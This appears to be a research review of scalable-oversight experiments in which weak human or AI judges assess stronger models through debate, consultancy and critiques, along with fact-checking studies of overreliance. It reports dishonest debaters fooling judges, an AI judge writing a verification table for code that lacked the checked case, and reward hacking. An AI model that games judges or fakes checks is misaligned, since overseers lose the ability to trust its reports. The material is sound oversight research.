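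Deference works well here because right answers outnumber wrong ones. If a consultant is right on 88 questions in 100, a judge who rejects some of its answers does better than one who accepts them all only by rejecting more of the 12 wrong answers than of the 88 right ones.

Even a fairly capable judge can fail this test. The last column shows what someone with the *R* and *W* of the human judges in 2023 would score if those rates stayed the same:

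| Questions | Accepting every answer | Judge with *R* = 87.5%, *W* = 60.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 88% | 84% |
| Text only | 84% | 83% |
| Images | 71% | 80% |

If accuracy is all that matters, this judge should stop rejecting answers once the consultant is right more than about 83% of the time. Doing so would raise the score but let every wrong answer through. The judge's rates would probably change, too. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges were less likely to catch wrong answers the consultant had chosen than ones the researchers had assigned, probably because consultants choose wrongly on harder questions.

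Kenton and colleagues also gave the consultant an opponent, a format they call open debate. AI judges did somewhat worse when the first debater had chosen the right answer and much better when it had chosen the wrong one. Overall accuracy on the questions with a hidden text was still lower than in open consultancy. Suppose an opponent lowers *R* by 5 points and raises *W* by 30, which raises Youden's index by 0.25. If the consultant is right 88% of the time, overall accuracy still falls by 0.8 points, because the judge loses 4.4 points when the consultant is right and gains only 3.6 when it is wrong.

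For training, the judges' errors may matter more than their average score. Kenton and colleagues warn that feedback from open consultancy could amplify a model's mistakes, because weak judges approve its wrong answers as well as its right ones. The lower-scoring format could therefore provide the better training signal.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied tasks in which the AI judge could see everything it needed. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of that model, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. The judge then decided whether the solution was right. The baseline was open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic.

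The researchers also reviewed transcripts to see whether judges had checked the solution themselves or only summarised what the others had written. The last two columns give the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge checked the solution itself. The macro-F1 score gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions.

| Stronger model and judge | Gain from debate in macro-F1 | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
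|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

A simpler prompt halved the first gain to 7.3 points, but the gain remained significant. The last two differences were not significant. In the three pairs that improved, judges endorsed fewer wrong solutions without rejecting noticeably more right ones, so they had not simply become more critical.

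Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs, and neither held in the other two. Five pairs are too few to tell whether each condition matters separately.

Pure deference to the critic would produce much the same pattern of scores, since a judge that copied the critic would improve only if the critic was better than it was. In the successful pairs, judges scored within 3 points of the critic, which is also consistent with copying. The transcripts provide evidence against copying, because nearly every reviewed correct verdict included some checking by the judge itself. However, an AI judge could adopt the critic's view first and write out a check afterward.

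In the gpt-oss pair, adding a critic cut the share of correct verdicts that involved independent checking from 82% to 31%, while the judge's score barely changed. A study that reported only scores would have missed this drop, so the transcripts are worth reading.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes two programming cases. In one, a program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program only checked whether the total was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge worked through the supplied examples, found no problem and accepted the program. The critic then pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing case. The judge derived the minimum itself, checked the case of three nodes and a total of 3, and saw that the total had to be at least 5. It rejected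 the program.

In the second case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when *n* was zero. The gpt-oss judge accepted the program with high confidence after writing a table of checks that included a special case for zero, which the code did not contain. Both judges had written something that looked like verification before accepting a faulty program, so someone still has to compare such checks with the code.

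In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, later rounds of argument added almost nothing. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement agreed 94–99% of the time with judges who saw the full debate. Later rounds may matter more when debate is used for training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used an AI judge's verdicts to train the debaters. When the judge was deliberately weakened, adding a critique improved accuracy, and adding a reply to the critique raised it further, nearly to the level reached with a standard judge and no reply.

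The weakest judges may do better when advisors cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had AI advisors work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest AI judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average and lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The paper attributes the weakest judge's gain to consensus being easier for weak judges to verify. But weak judges would also improve by accepting the consensus without checking it, if the advisors usually settled on the right answer.

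Giving an AI judge a way to check facts can make it easier to fool. In an informal 2026 experiment, Llama models debated questions about fictional worlds, and the judge could ask another model whether claims matched the source text. The dishonest debater fooled the larger judge in 1.9% of 318 debates when the judge could ask no questions, 8.8% when it could ask one and 9.4% when it could ask two. The rate fell to 5.3% with five questions and to zero with twenty, though only 39 debates used twenty. A smaller judge also did worse with a few questions than with none.

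Transcripts showed two main causes of the new mistakes. Sometimes the fact-checking model answered "no" to an honest claim because the text did not mention one detail, and the judge turned against the honest debater. At other times the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and gave that side too much credit. A better fact-checker might fix the first problem, but the second would remain even if all its answers were correct.

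## Debates in which prior beliefs were recorded first

Michael and colleagues chose stories that judges could know almost nothing about. On most real questions people already have a view, and researchers can record it by asking for an answer, showing the debate or consultancy, and asking again. Recchia and colleagues did this with probabilities in their law, medicine and Lojban studies. If each answer is simply right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes:

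| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | Kept | Corrupted |
| **Wrong at first** | Corrected | Still wrong |

The change in accuracy is the share of corrections minus the share of corruptions.

### What guessing does to the table

Suppose 100 judges know nothing about a two-option question, ignore the debate, and guess at random before and after it. On average, 25 are right both times, 25 are wrong both times, 25 switch from wrong to right (corrections), and 25 switch from right to wrong (corruptions). Half of those who started wrong end up right, although nobody learned anything. Accuracy stays at 50% because the corruptions cancel the corrections.

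If the same judges remembered their first guesses and repeated them, both counts would be zero. Real people fall somewhere in between. Parmentier and Lamine (*Interpreting gains and losses in conceptual test using Item Response Theory*, 2015) discuss students who took a physics test twice in one week. The students corrected 18% of their wrong answers and changed 20% of their right answers to wrong ones. The paper's model predicts about 35% for each if students learn nothing and forget their first answers. Parmentier and Lamine think memory explains most of the difference.

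A debate experiment therefore needs a group that answers twice with no debate in between. Neither of the two experiments below had one.

Statistical models can replace some of this missing information. Cor and Sood (2016), in *Guessing and Forgetting*, built one to measure what people learn from events such as Deliberative Polls, where members of the public discuss policy. For questions without a "don't know" option, Cor and Sood, in *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, divide people into those who guess both times (a share *G*), those who guess at first and know the answer later (*L*), and those who know it throughout (*K*). If a guess is right with probability γ, the four outcomes have these probabilities:

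- Kept: γ²*G* + γ*L* + *K*
- Corrupted: γ(1 − γ)*G*
- Corrected: γ(1 − γ)*G* + (1 − γ)*L*
- Still wrong: (1 − γ)²*G*

Subtracting corruptions from corrections leaves (1 − γ)*L*, where *L* is the share of people who learned the answer and γ is the chance of guessing it correctly. With two options, accuracy rises by only half of *L*, because half of the learners had already guessed correctly. In the Deliberative Polls, adjusting for guessing raised estimates of learning by about 13%.

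The model assumes that the second guess is independent of the first, an assumption people violate if they remember their first guess. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) makes the same assumption when it corrects for guessing in a language model's answers before and after further training.

A simpler estimate avoids this problem. Suppose judges guess whenever they don't know the answer, and the debate leads them to the truth on some share of those questions. On the rest, they are still right half the time, whether they keep their guess or make a new one. The share led to the truth is then the proportional fall in errors, 1 − (errors after ÷ errors before). In a consultancy where the consultant is right half the time, this share equals the checking rate *v* in the overseer tree.

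### Controversial claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States. Half had mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne bacteria and viruses than surgical ones.

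GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. Each session had three rounds, and judges could ask questions. The AI could cite both reliable and misleading sources, but judges could not read the sources and had to rely on its arguments. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judges and format | Sessions | Right before | Right after | Corrected | Corrupted |
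|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | 36 | 20 |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% | 35 | 52 |
| Sceptical, debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | 38 | 23 |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% | 44 | 33 |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy lowered accuracy among mainstream judges and raised it among sceptics, so debate's final advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and a statistically insignificant 4.7 points for sceptics.

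The comparison between formats has a weakness because Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The first answers show that the debate judges didn't know much more (63.2% right, against 61.4% for the consultancy judges), but they may have been more careful, and they had already practised.

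### When the consultant disagrees with the judge

Rahman and colleagues also split the consultancies by whether the consultant argued for the judge's first answer:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant | Sessions | Right after, all | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agreed | 135 | 89.6% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| Wrong | Agreed | 90 | 18.9% | 9.3% | 27.7% |
| Wrong | Disagreed | 83 | 74.7% | 77.5% | 72.1% |
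| Right | Disagreed | 140 | 49.3% | 39.5% | 60.9% |

In the 223 sessions where the consultant disagreed with the judge, average accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that disagreement often triggers resistance, but judges moved to the consultant's side in 133 of these sessions, or 60%. Accuracy fell because judges were usually right at first, so a consultant who disagreed with them was usually wrong.

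When a consultant argued against a judge's initial answer, the judge switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% of the time if the consultant was wrong. Checking could explain this gap, but so could prior knowledge. The judges who faced a right consultant had started out wrong, so none of them knew the answer, whereas some of those who faced a wrong consultant already knew the answer and had reason to keep it.

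The overseer tree provides an illustrative test of this explanation. An unaided accuracy of 61.4% implies that judges knew 23% of the answers, or 37% of those they first got right. If judges who had guessed right switched as often as those who had guessed wrong, judges would abandon 47% of their right answers when the consultant opposed them, and they actually abandoned 51%. When the consultant agreed with them, judges abandoned 19% of their wrong answers. The same reasoning predicts that they would abandon 12% of their right ones, and they actually abandoned 10%.

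Prior knowledge without any successful checking therefore reproduces the pooled results closely. Adding up the rows by whether the consultant was right gives *R* = 83.9% and *W* = 37.4%. Solving the equations then gives *d* = 0.59 and *v* ≈ −0.02, though the estimate of *v* could easily be off by 0.15.

The calculation matches the pooled result but not the result for either group. Mainstream judges abandoned 61% of their right answers when a consultant argued against them, more than the predicted 45%, which suggests that some gave up answers they knew. Sceptics abandoned 39%, less than the predicted 50%. They may have checked more, or been less willing to believe an AI.

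Judges whose first answer was right abandoned it in 41% of consultancies when their confidence was low and in 27% when it was high. Selective deference predicts that judges will abandon right answers less often when they are more confident. But in that 27%, the judge either didn't know the answer in the tree's sense or let the consultant talk them out of it.

### Unfamiliar technologies

Most people had opinions about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that people were less likely to know about, including quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. Their five human experiments produced 507 judgments.

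Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers used these answers to keep similar numbers of participants with right and wrong general beliefs. Participants then judged a specific claim, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. They judged it again after a debate or consultancy with Claude Opus 4.5.

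Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (*p* = .028, corrected for multiple tests) and went from 51.25% to 48.75% after consultancy (*p* = 1.0). Carro and colleagues report switches as shares of all judges in a group. The last two columns convert these figures to shares of the judges who could have made each switch.

| General belief and format | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted |
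|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, debate | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 of 18 | 2 of 29 |
| Wrong, debate | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 of 36 | 2 of 9 |
| Right, consultancy | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 10 of 19 | 11 of 29 |
| Wrong, consultancy | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 6 of 20 | 7 of 12 |

With debate, people with a wrong general belief and people without one both corrected about a third of their wrong answers. The misinformed group gained more, 24 points compared with 9, because it had twice as many wrong answers to correct.

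The overall rise of 16 points probably overestimates debate's effect. The group that gained 16 points had an unusually low starting score, and some of its gain may be a return to normal. Two of the other experiments began with the same steps, before participants discussed the question with other people or with AI models. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105 people in the other, and neither rise was significant after correction. Combining all three experiments provides much more data, with accuracy among 324 people rising 10 points, from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 corrections and 25 corruptions.

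Discussion among people after the debate barely changed accuracy (63.0% to 62.2%) but raised average confidence from 66 to 71 out of 100. Consultancy raised confidence more, from 57 to 73, without improving accuracy.

### Does the correction carry over to another claim?

In a further experiment, 89 people read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim about the same technology. For example, if someone learned from a debate on aviation policy that supersonic airliners existed, they should find it easier to judge a claim about a crash involving one. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first claim before the debate and 58.4% on the second claim afterwards.

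Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that debate's benefit transfers, because the final score was almost the same as in the ordinary debates. The evidence is weak because the 95% interval for the final score runs from 49% to 67%, which includes chance, and the difference between the two kinds of debate could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction. The before and after questions were also different, so a person could go from wrong to right just because the second question was easier for them.

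Even clear evidence of transfer would not show whether judges had checked the arguments or only been persuaded by them, because a judge who believed the honest debater without testing anything would apply the new belief to the next claim just as well.

### Fitting a tree to the switches

The published results from Carro and colleagues are not enough to fit the full overseer tree. The consultancy results are not split by whether the consultant was right, so *R* and *W* are unknown, and a debate has no single advisor to defer to. Carro and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers may be able to split the consultancy results this way.

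A smaller probability tree fits the ordinary debates. With probability *t*, the debate leads the judge to the truth. Otherwise, with probability *s*, the judge switches for reasons unrelated to the truth. The judge therefore corrupts a right answer with probability (1 − *t*)*s* and corrects a wrong one with probability *t* + (1 − *t*)*s*. Across the three experiments, judges corrected 34.7% of wrong answers and corrupted 15.9% of right ones, which gives *t* = 0.19 and *s* = 0.20. In the consultancies, *t* is about zero and *s* is about 0.43.

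These values are illustrative. The tree fits two parameters to two switching rates, so the fit can't fail. The tree also leaves out prior knowledge. That is acceptable here because people started near 50%, but in the COVID-19 experiment it would make *t* too high, because judges who knew an answer would rarely abandon it.

The independent guesses in Cor and Sood's model would be a poor substitute. If γ is one half, the number of judges who are wrong both times should equal the number who go from right to wrong. In the debates on technologies, 109 judges were wrong both times and 25 went from right to wrong. In the COVID-19 debates, the numbers were 91 and 43. Judges mostly kept their first answers, so a tree for these data needs a branch for keeping the first answer.

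### Where debate's advantage comes from

Putting the switching rates side by side shows something that the accuracy scores hide:

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% | 19% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% | −3% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate (three experiments) | 35% | 16% | 20% |
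| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% | −5% |

Debate did not correct more wrong answers than consultancy in either study. It did better because it corrupted fewer right ones. Judges in consultancy can correct many mistakes without checking anything, because half the consultants argue for the right answer and judges often follow them. A high correction rate is therefore poor evidence of verification unless the corruption rate is much lower.

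In the COVID-19 experiment, corruptions halved while corrections stayed the same, so judges must have been responding to something that differed between the true and false sides. A debate always includes someone defending the judge's first answer, which might make judges reluctant to change it, but reluctance alone would have reduced corrections too.

Errors fell by 19% and 20% after debate in the two studies, with margins of error of roughly 13 and 10 points. If judges guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, debate led them to the truth on about a fifth of the questions they couldn't answer. The figures for consultancy are close to zero but less precise, especially in the smaller study by Carro and colleagues.

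Judges did much better in the consultancies about unread stories, where they could ask for verified quotations. Judges in the two later experiments had no such quotations to check the consultant's claims against, which may explain why the consultancies in those experiments added so little.

Averages can also hide opposite changes. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to judge with either a right or a wrong general belief, and its average accuracy barely changed after consultancy or debate. After consultancy, however, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the right belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the wrong one. Carro and colleagues think the model was deferring to the consultant in both cases. Debate instead moved the model slightly further towards the belief it had been given, so accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the right belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the wrong one.

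### Checking or persuasion?

Recording answers before a debate shows how much of the final score prior knowledge could explain. In the COVID-19 debates, 63.2% of judgments were right before the AI said anything, so only the 6.9-point rise needs another explanation. Without that baseline, the final score of 70.1% would look like much stronger evidence for debate.

The rise could still come from either checking or persuasion. If honest debaters are usually more convincing, judges who just follow whoever is more convincing will also produce more corrections than corruptions.

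Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the persuasion strategies in the debate transcripts. Both models found conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of the debates, more often than any other strategy, and emotional appeals were rare. Judges therefore had evidence to consider, but the debaters' arguments don't show whether judges tested that evidence before accepting it.

The judges' explanations might provide more evidence. Rahman and colleagues asked for a written justification after each final answer, and other researchers could count how many of these name a specific flaw in the rejected side's case. They would need to compare corrected answers with corrupted ones, since a judge can also claim to find a flaw in a true argument.

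### Asking first may change the final answer

People who commit to an answer before seeing advice may treat that advice differently from people who see it immediately. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) studied the timing of advice in three experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that delaying advice, or showing it selectively, can reduce overreliance on wrong advice but makes people reject or miss more right advice. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy with immediate advice.

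The results depend on how the delay works. In the first experiment, people could ask for advice and did so on 27% of trials. They followed the advice they requested more often than advice that appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. In the second, everyone saw the AI's verdict and could also ask for a similarity score. Those who asked followed the verdict less often, which suggests that they already doubted it.

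The third experiment is closest to a before-and-after debate. Its 86 participants answered first in one condition and saw the AI's verdict only if it differed from theirs. They could then change their answer. In another condition, they saw the verdict alongside the photographs. The table gives shares of all trials:

| | Verdict shown immediately | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right verdict | 5.6% | 4.0% |
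| Accepted a wrong verdict after seeing it | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its verdict | – | 1.9% |

When people answered first, they made both kinds of error less often after seeing advice, which doesn't match the broader conclusion about underreliance. But people never saw the AI's verdict when they had already made the same mistake on their own. Counting those cases, they ended up agreeing with a wrong AI on 2.8% of trials when they answered first and 2.1% when they saw its verdict immediately.

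In terms of the quantities used for the overseer tree, answering first raised *R* from 94% to 96% and lowered *W* from 72% to 62%. People were still reluctant to give up their first answers, and kept 41% of their wrong ones when the AI correctly disagreed.

These results don't isolate the effect of asking for an answer first, because the answer-first condition also hid the verdict whenever the person and the AI agreed. The condition without AI advice asked for only one answer, so it doesn't show how many people would have changed their minds on a second look. A debate experiment could isolate the effect of asking for an answer first by randomly assigning some judges to see the debate without answering first, then comparing their final accuracy with that of judges who answered twice.

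## Fact-checking studies: kinds of AI help and records of actual checking

Judges in the debates about COVID-19 could not open the sources the AI cited. People in fact-checking experiments usually can, and some researchers record whether they do.

### People and an AI rating the same sentences

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind. The experiments used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

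The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, who could research each sentence on the web. The researchers did not select them for fact-checking skill. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and used the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict.

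Individual people were right on 75.1% of sentences and the AI on 87.7%. A majority vote among the people who had rated a sentence was right on 80.6%. Jain and colleagues combined the AI's verdicts with the majority votes, using the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the majority vote otherwise. This combination was right on 89.3% of sentences, significantly better than the AI alone (*p* = .012).

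### Selective deference as a rule

The whole gain comes from the 280 sentences that the rule sent to people. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Because these sentences are about 15% of the set, the 10.8-point difference adds 1.6 points to the overall score.

This is selective deference built into the system. A rule based on the AI's confidence determines when to defer, and the people never see the AI's verdict. They research the chatbot's sentences, but nobody examines the AI rater's work. The gain requires only that people do better than the AI where the AI is unsure.

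The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 errors. About 125 of them were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so the rule leaves them uncorrected. Even if people judged their 280 sentences perfectly, the combination would score only 93.5% and still miss more than half of the AI's errors. Jain and colleagues caution that other AI raters may not have such reliable confidence scores. They also chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to score the combination, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

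### Evidence, verdicts or both

The researchers next divided a new round of raters into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help, and the other nine had different kinds of help from the AI. Some saw only the AI's search results. Others also saw the evidence it had selected, as word-for-word quotations with links. Others saw its reasoning, verdict or confidence, in various combinations. One group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate.

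The published figures allow estimates for six of the nine kinds of help on the 280 low-confidence sentences. Values marked "about" were reconstructed from overall accuracies and regression coefficients.

| What people saw | Right when AI right (*R*) | Right when AI wrong (*W*) | Youden's index | *d* | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.33 | – | – |
| Search results | about 72% | about 64% | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
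| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Verdict and confidence | about 78% | about 53% | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | about 46% | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Two opposing outputs | about 69% | about 59% | 0.28 | −0.01 | −0.08 |

Unaided people did worse on the sentences the AI got wrong, so the last two columns use the correction for overlapping errors. Without it, people who had never seen the AI's work would appear to defer on 15% of the sentences they didn't know. The checking rate *v* has a narrower meaning than usual because the unaided group could already search the web, so it includes only the successful checking that the AI's help added. These figures are rough illustrations, partly because the researchers counted "can't confidently assess"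 as a wrong answer, while the tree assumes that people who don't know will guess.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the evidence produced the highest accuracy of any condition on sentences the AI judged correctly, about 15 points above no help, and the lowest on sentences it judged incorrectly, about 16 points below no help. Youden's index hardly changed, so people followed the AI more without getting better at telling when it was wrong.

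Evidence without a verdict raised the index by 0.10 and produced little deference. The margin of error for that increase is about 0.08 if every rating is independent, but the true margin is wider because each person rated dozens of sentences. The result is consistent with Jain and colleagues' own tests, in which evidence significantly improved accuracy compared with no help where the AI was right (*p* = .009) and did no detectable harm where it was wrong.

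A hidden verdict can still influence people, because an AI that has classified a sentence as false may select quotations that make it look false. Jain and colleagues also point out that the AI's evidence may be sound even when its verdict is wrong. Some sentences in the *W* column may therefore have come with good evidence, which would help people reach the right answer. The benefit might be smaller if the quotations were misleading.

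Showing people two opposing outputs did not help, although arguments for both answers had seemed to help in Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment. Jain and colleagues note that their model was not trained to argue for both sides, and that people may have ignored the display because it contained twice as much text as any other.

### Bonuses and practice

The researchers also tested a bonus equal to people's hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. With the bonus, unaided people were right on 67.1% of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% without it. But people who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were still right on only about 40% of these sentences, judging from the regression results. The bonus seems to have made people more careful when they worked alone, but not to have helped those who were shown a wrong verdict.

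Practice made more difference. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1%, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing raters everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (*p* = .004).

In the best result from Jain and colleagues, the combination scored 91.3% when people had the AI's evidence and 89.3% when they had no help. But the unaided votes came from the first round, while the votes with evidence came from a later round that was open to people who had already taken part. In the final round, which tested both conditions at the same time, the scores were 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it. Much of the apparent two-point benefit may have come from practice.

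Every kind of help also made people slower. The researchers suggest that people who saw the evidence may have spent the extra time visiting the linked pages, but timing data alone can't confirm this.

### Clicks and searches

The experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* recorded link clicks and web searches. Its 192 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with help from an AI whose prepared answers were correct for four of them. One group saw no sign of the AI's uncertainty. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading that marked uncertain words. Everyone could open the AI's links or use a Google search panel beside the question.

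| Uncertainty shown for | *R* | *W* | Youden's index | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 48.3% | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 44.9% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 48.1% | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 42.7% | 0.31 | 0.67 |

Step-by-step scores reduced recorded checking. Average link clicks per question fell from 0.56 to 0.32, and searches fell from 0.34 to 0.25, but Youden's index and *d* hardly changed. Shading the words had no significant effect on clicks or searches, but it made people agree with the AI more often, and *d* rose from 0.50 to 0.67.

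If the lost clicks and searches had usually led to successful checks, the index should have fallen, but perhaps they rarely did. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but scored only 50%. The step-by-step scores may also have helped people find errors without leaving the page, as the researchers suggest. The comparison can't rule out a modest drop in the index, since the difference between the two indices has a margin of error of about 0.13.

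People using ordinary chatbots click less than these participants, who had a search panel in front of them and were answering medical questions. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. They gave no instructions about the references and recorded when students hovered over or clicked on them. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Most average satisfaction ratings for the answers were still above 4 out of 5. The sample is too small to rank the chatbots, but the low rates match a much larger record of everyday behaviour. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), only 1% of visits to results pages with an AI-written summary led to a click on a source cited in it.

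Low click rates matter because checking seems to help. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people who verified sources were better at judging when to rely on an AI, although they still accepted some wrong answers.

### Some people always check and others never do

An average click rate can hide large differences between people. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions with four options each. Every question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers, chosen at random for each person, were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or use any other tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

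Eighty-two people visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit such sites, but whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference. Checking was therefore mostly a habit, closer to a mixture over people (some check and others don't) than a mixture over trials (each person checks some of the time). A hierarchical model that assumes a single-peaked distribution of checking rates across people would describe this group badly.

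Visiting more of these websites did not predict accuracy, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. This may be because the researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results, so a search could easily seem to confirm a mistake. Consulting other AI tools predicted higher accuracy overall, but the association was statistically significant only when the chatbot was right.

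The experiment also varied the chatbot's tone. Half the participants saw a warm version that used emojis and praised their questions, and the other half saw a neutral version. Participants who saw the warm version agreed more often with its wrong answers (*p* = .030), and probably with its right answers too (*p* = .057), but they were no less likely to visit other websites. This pattern is consistent with a rise in *d* and no change in *v* in the tree.

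### Behaviour that goes with missed errors

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded much more detailed behaviour. Their 77 participants ranked items for survival on the moon and in a desert, summarised a 700-word article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They worked with GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to introduce particular errors and defend them. For the summary and the trip plan, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of these errors that remained in the participant's work. For the ranking task, the measure depended on how much worse people did with the AI than without it.

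The software recorded mouse movements, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers cut these records into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used a clustering method to group similar sequences. Of 154 groups, 54 passed their tests on held-out data, and 18 of those had notably high or low overreliance. They identified five patterns:

| Behaviour | With high overreliance | With low overreliance |
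|---|---|---|
| Copying, in the travel task | Five or six copy-and-pastes a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Starting the article or travel task | – | Reading the task page before turning to the AI |
| Consulting the AI, in the ranking task | Returning to the AI for each item | Reading its answer, then ranking the items alone |
| Editing, in the article task | Fast scrolling and long pastes | Small changes at specific points |
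| Hesitating, in the ranking task | A long pause, then follow-up questions to the AI | – |

The nine people in the last pattern seem to have suspected a mistake, but they consulted only the AI that had made it and were still highly overreliant. One wrote that they had explained their disagreement to the AI and "it convinced me". Counting follow-up questions as checks can therefore be misleading.

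These patterns are correlations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure or low motivation could produce the same behaviour and that they have no direct evidence of what people were thinking. They also consider their dataset too small to build a model that predicts overreliance.

### Testing the tree against a log

The overseer tree estimates checking from right and wrong verdicts alone, so a log of behaviour can test that estimate independently. A researcher would divide the questions by whether the person opened a relevant source, then estimate *v* for each set. If the tree measures what it is meant to, *v* should be near zero where the log shows no sign of checking and higher where it does.

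Suppose people know 20% of the answers and open a source on only 40% of the questions. When they open a source on a question they can't already answer, they find the truth half the time. When they neither know nor find the truth, they defer 60% of the time.

| Questions | *R* | *W* | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source opened | 92% | 68% | 0.50 |
| No source opened | 84% | 36% | 0 |
| All | 87.2% | 48.8% | 0.20 |

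A study without a log could report only the bottom row. If that row's *v* of 0.20 came from something other than opening sources, such as a confident tone that happens to accompany right answers, the other two rows could also each have a *v* of about 0.20.

A log also makes the model testable. The researcher has seven free quantities: unaided accuracy, how often people open a source when the AI is right and when it is wrong, and the four accuracies in the first two rows. A tree with one *k*, one *d*, two rates of opening sources and two values of *v* has six parameters, which leaves one degree of freedom. Fixing *v* at zero where the log is empty leaves two degrees of freedom.

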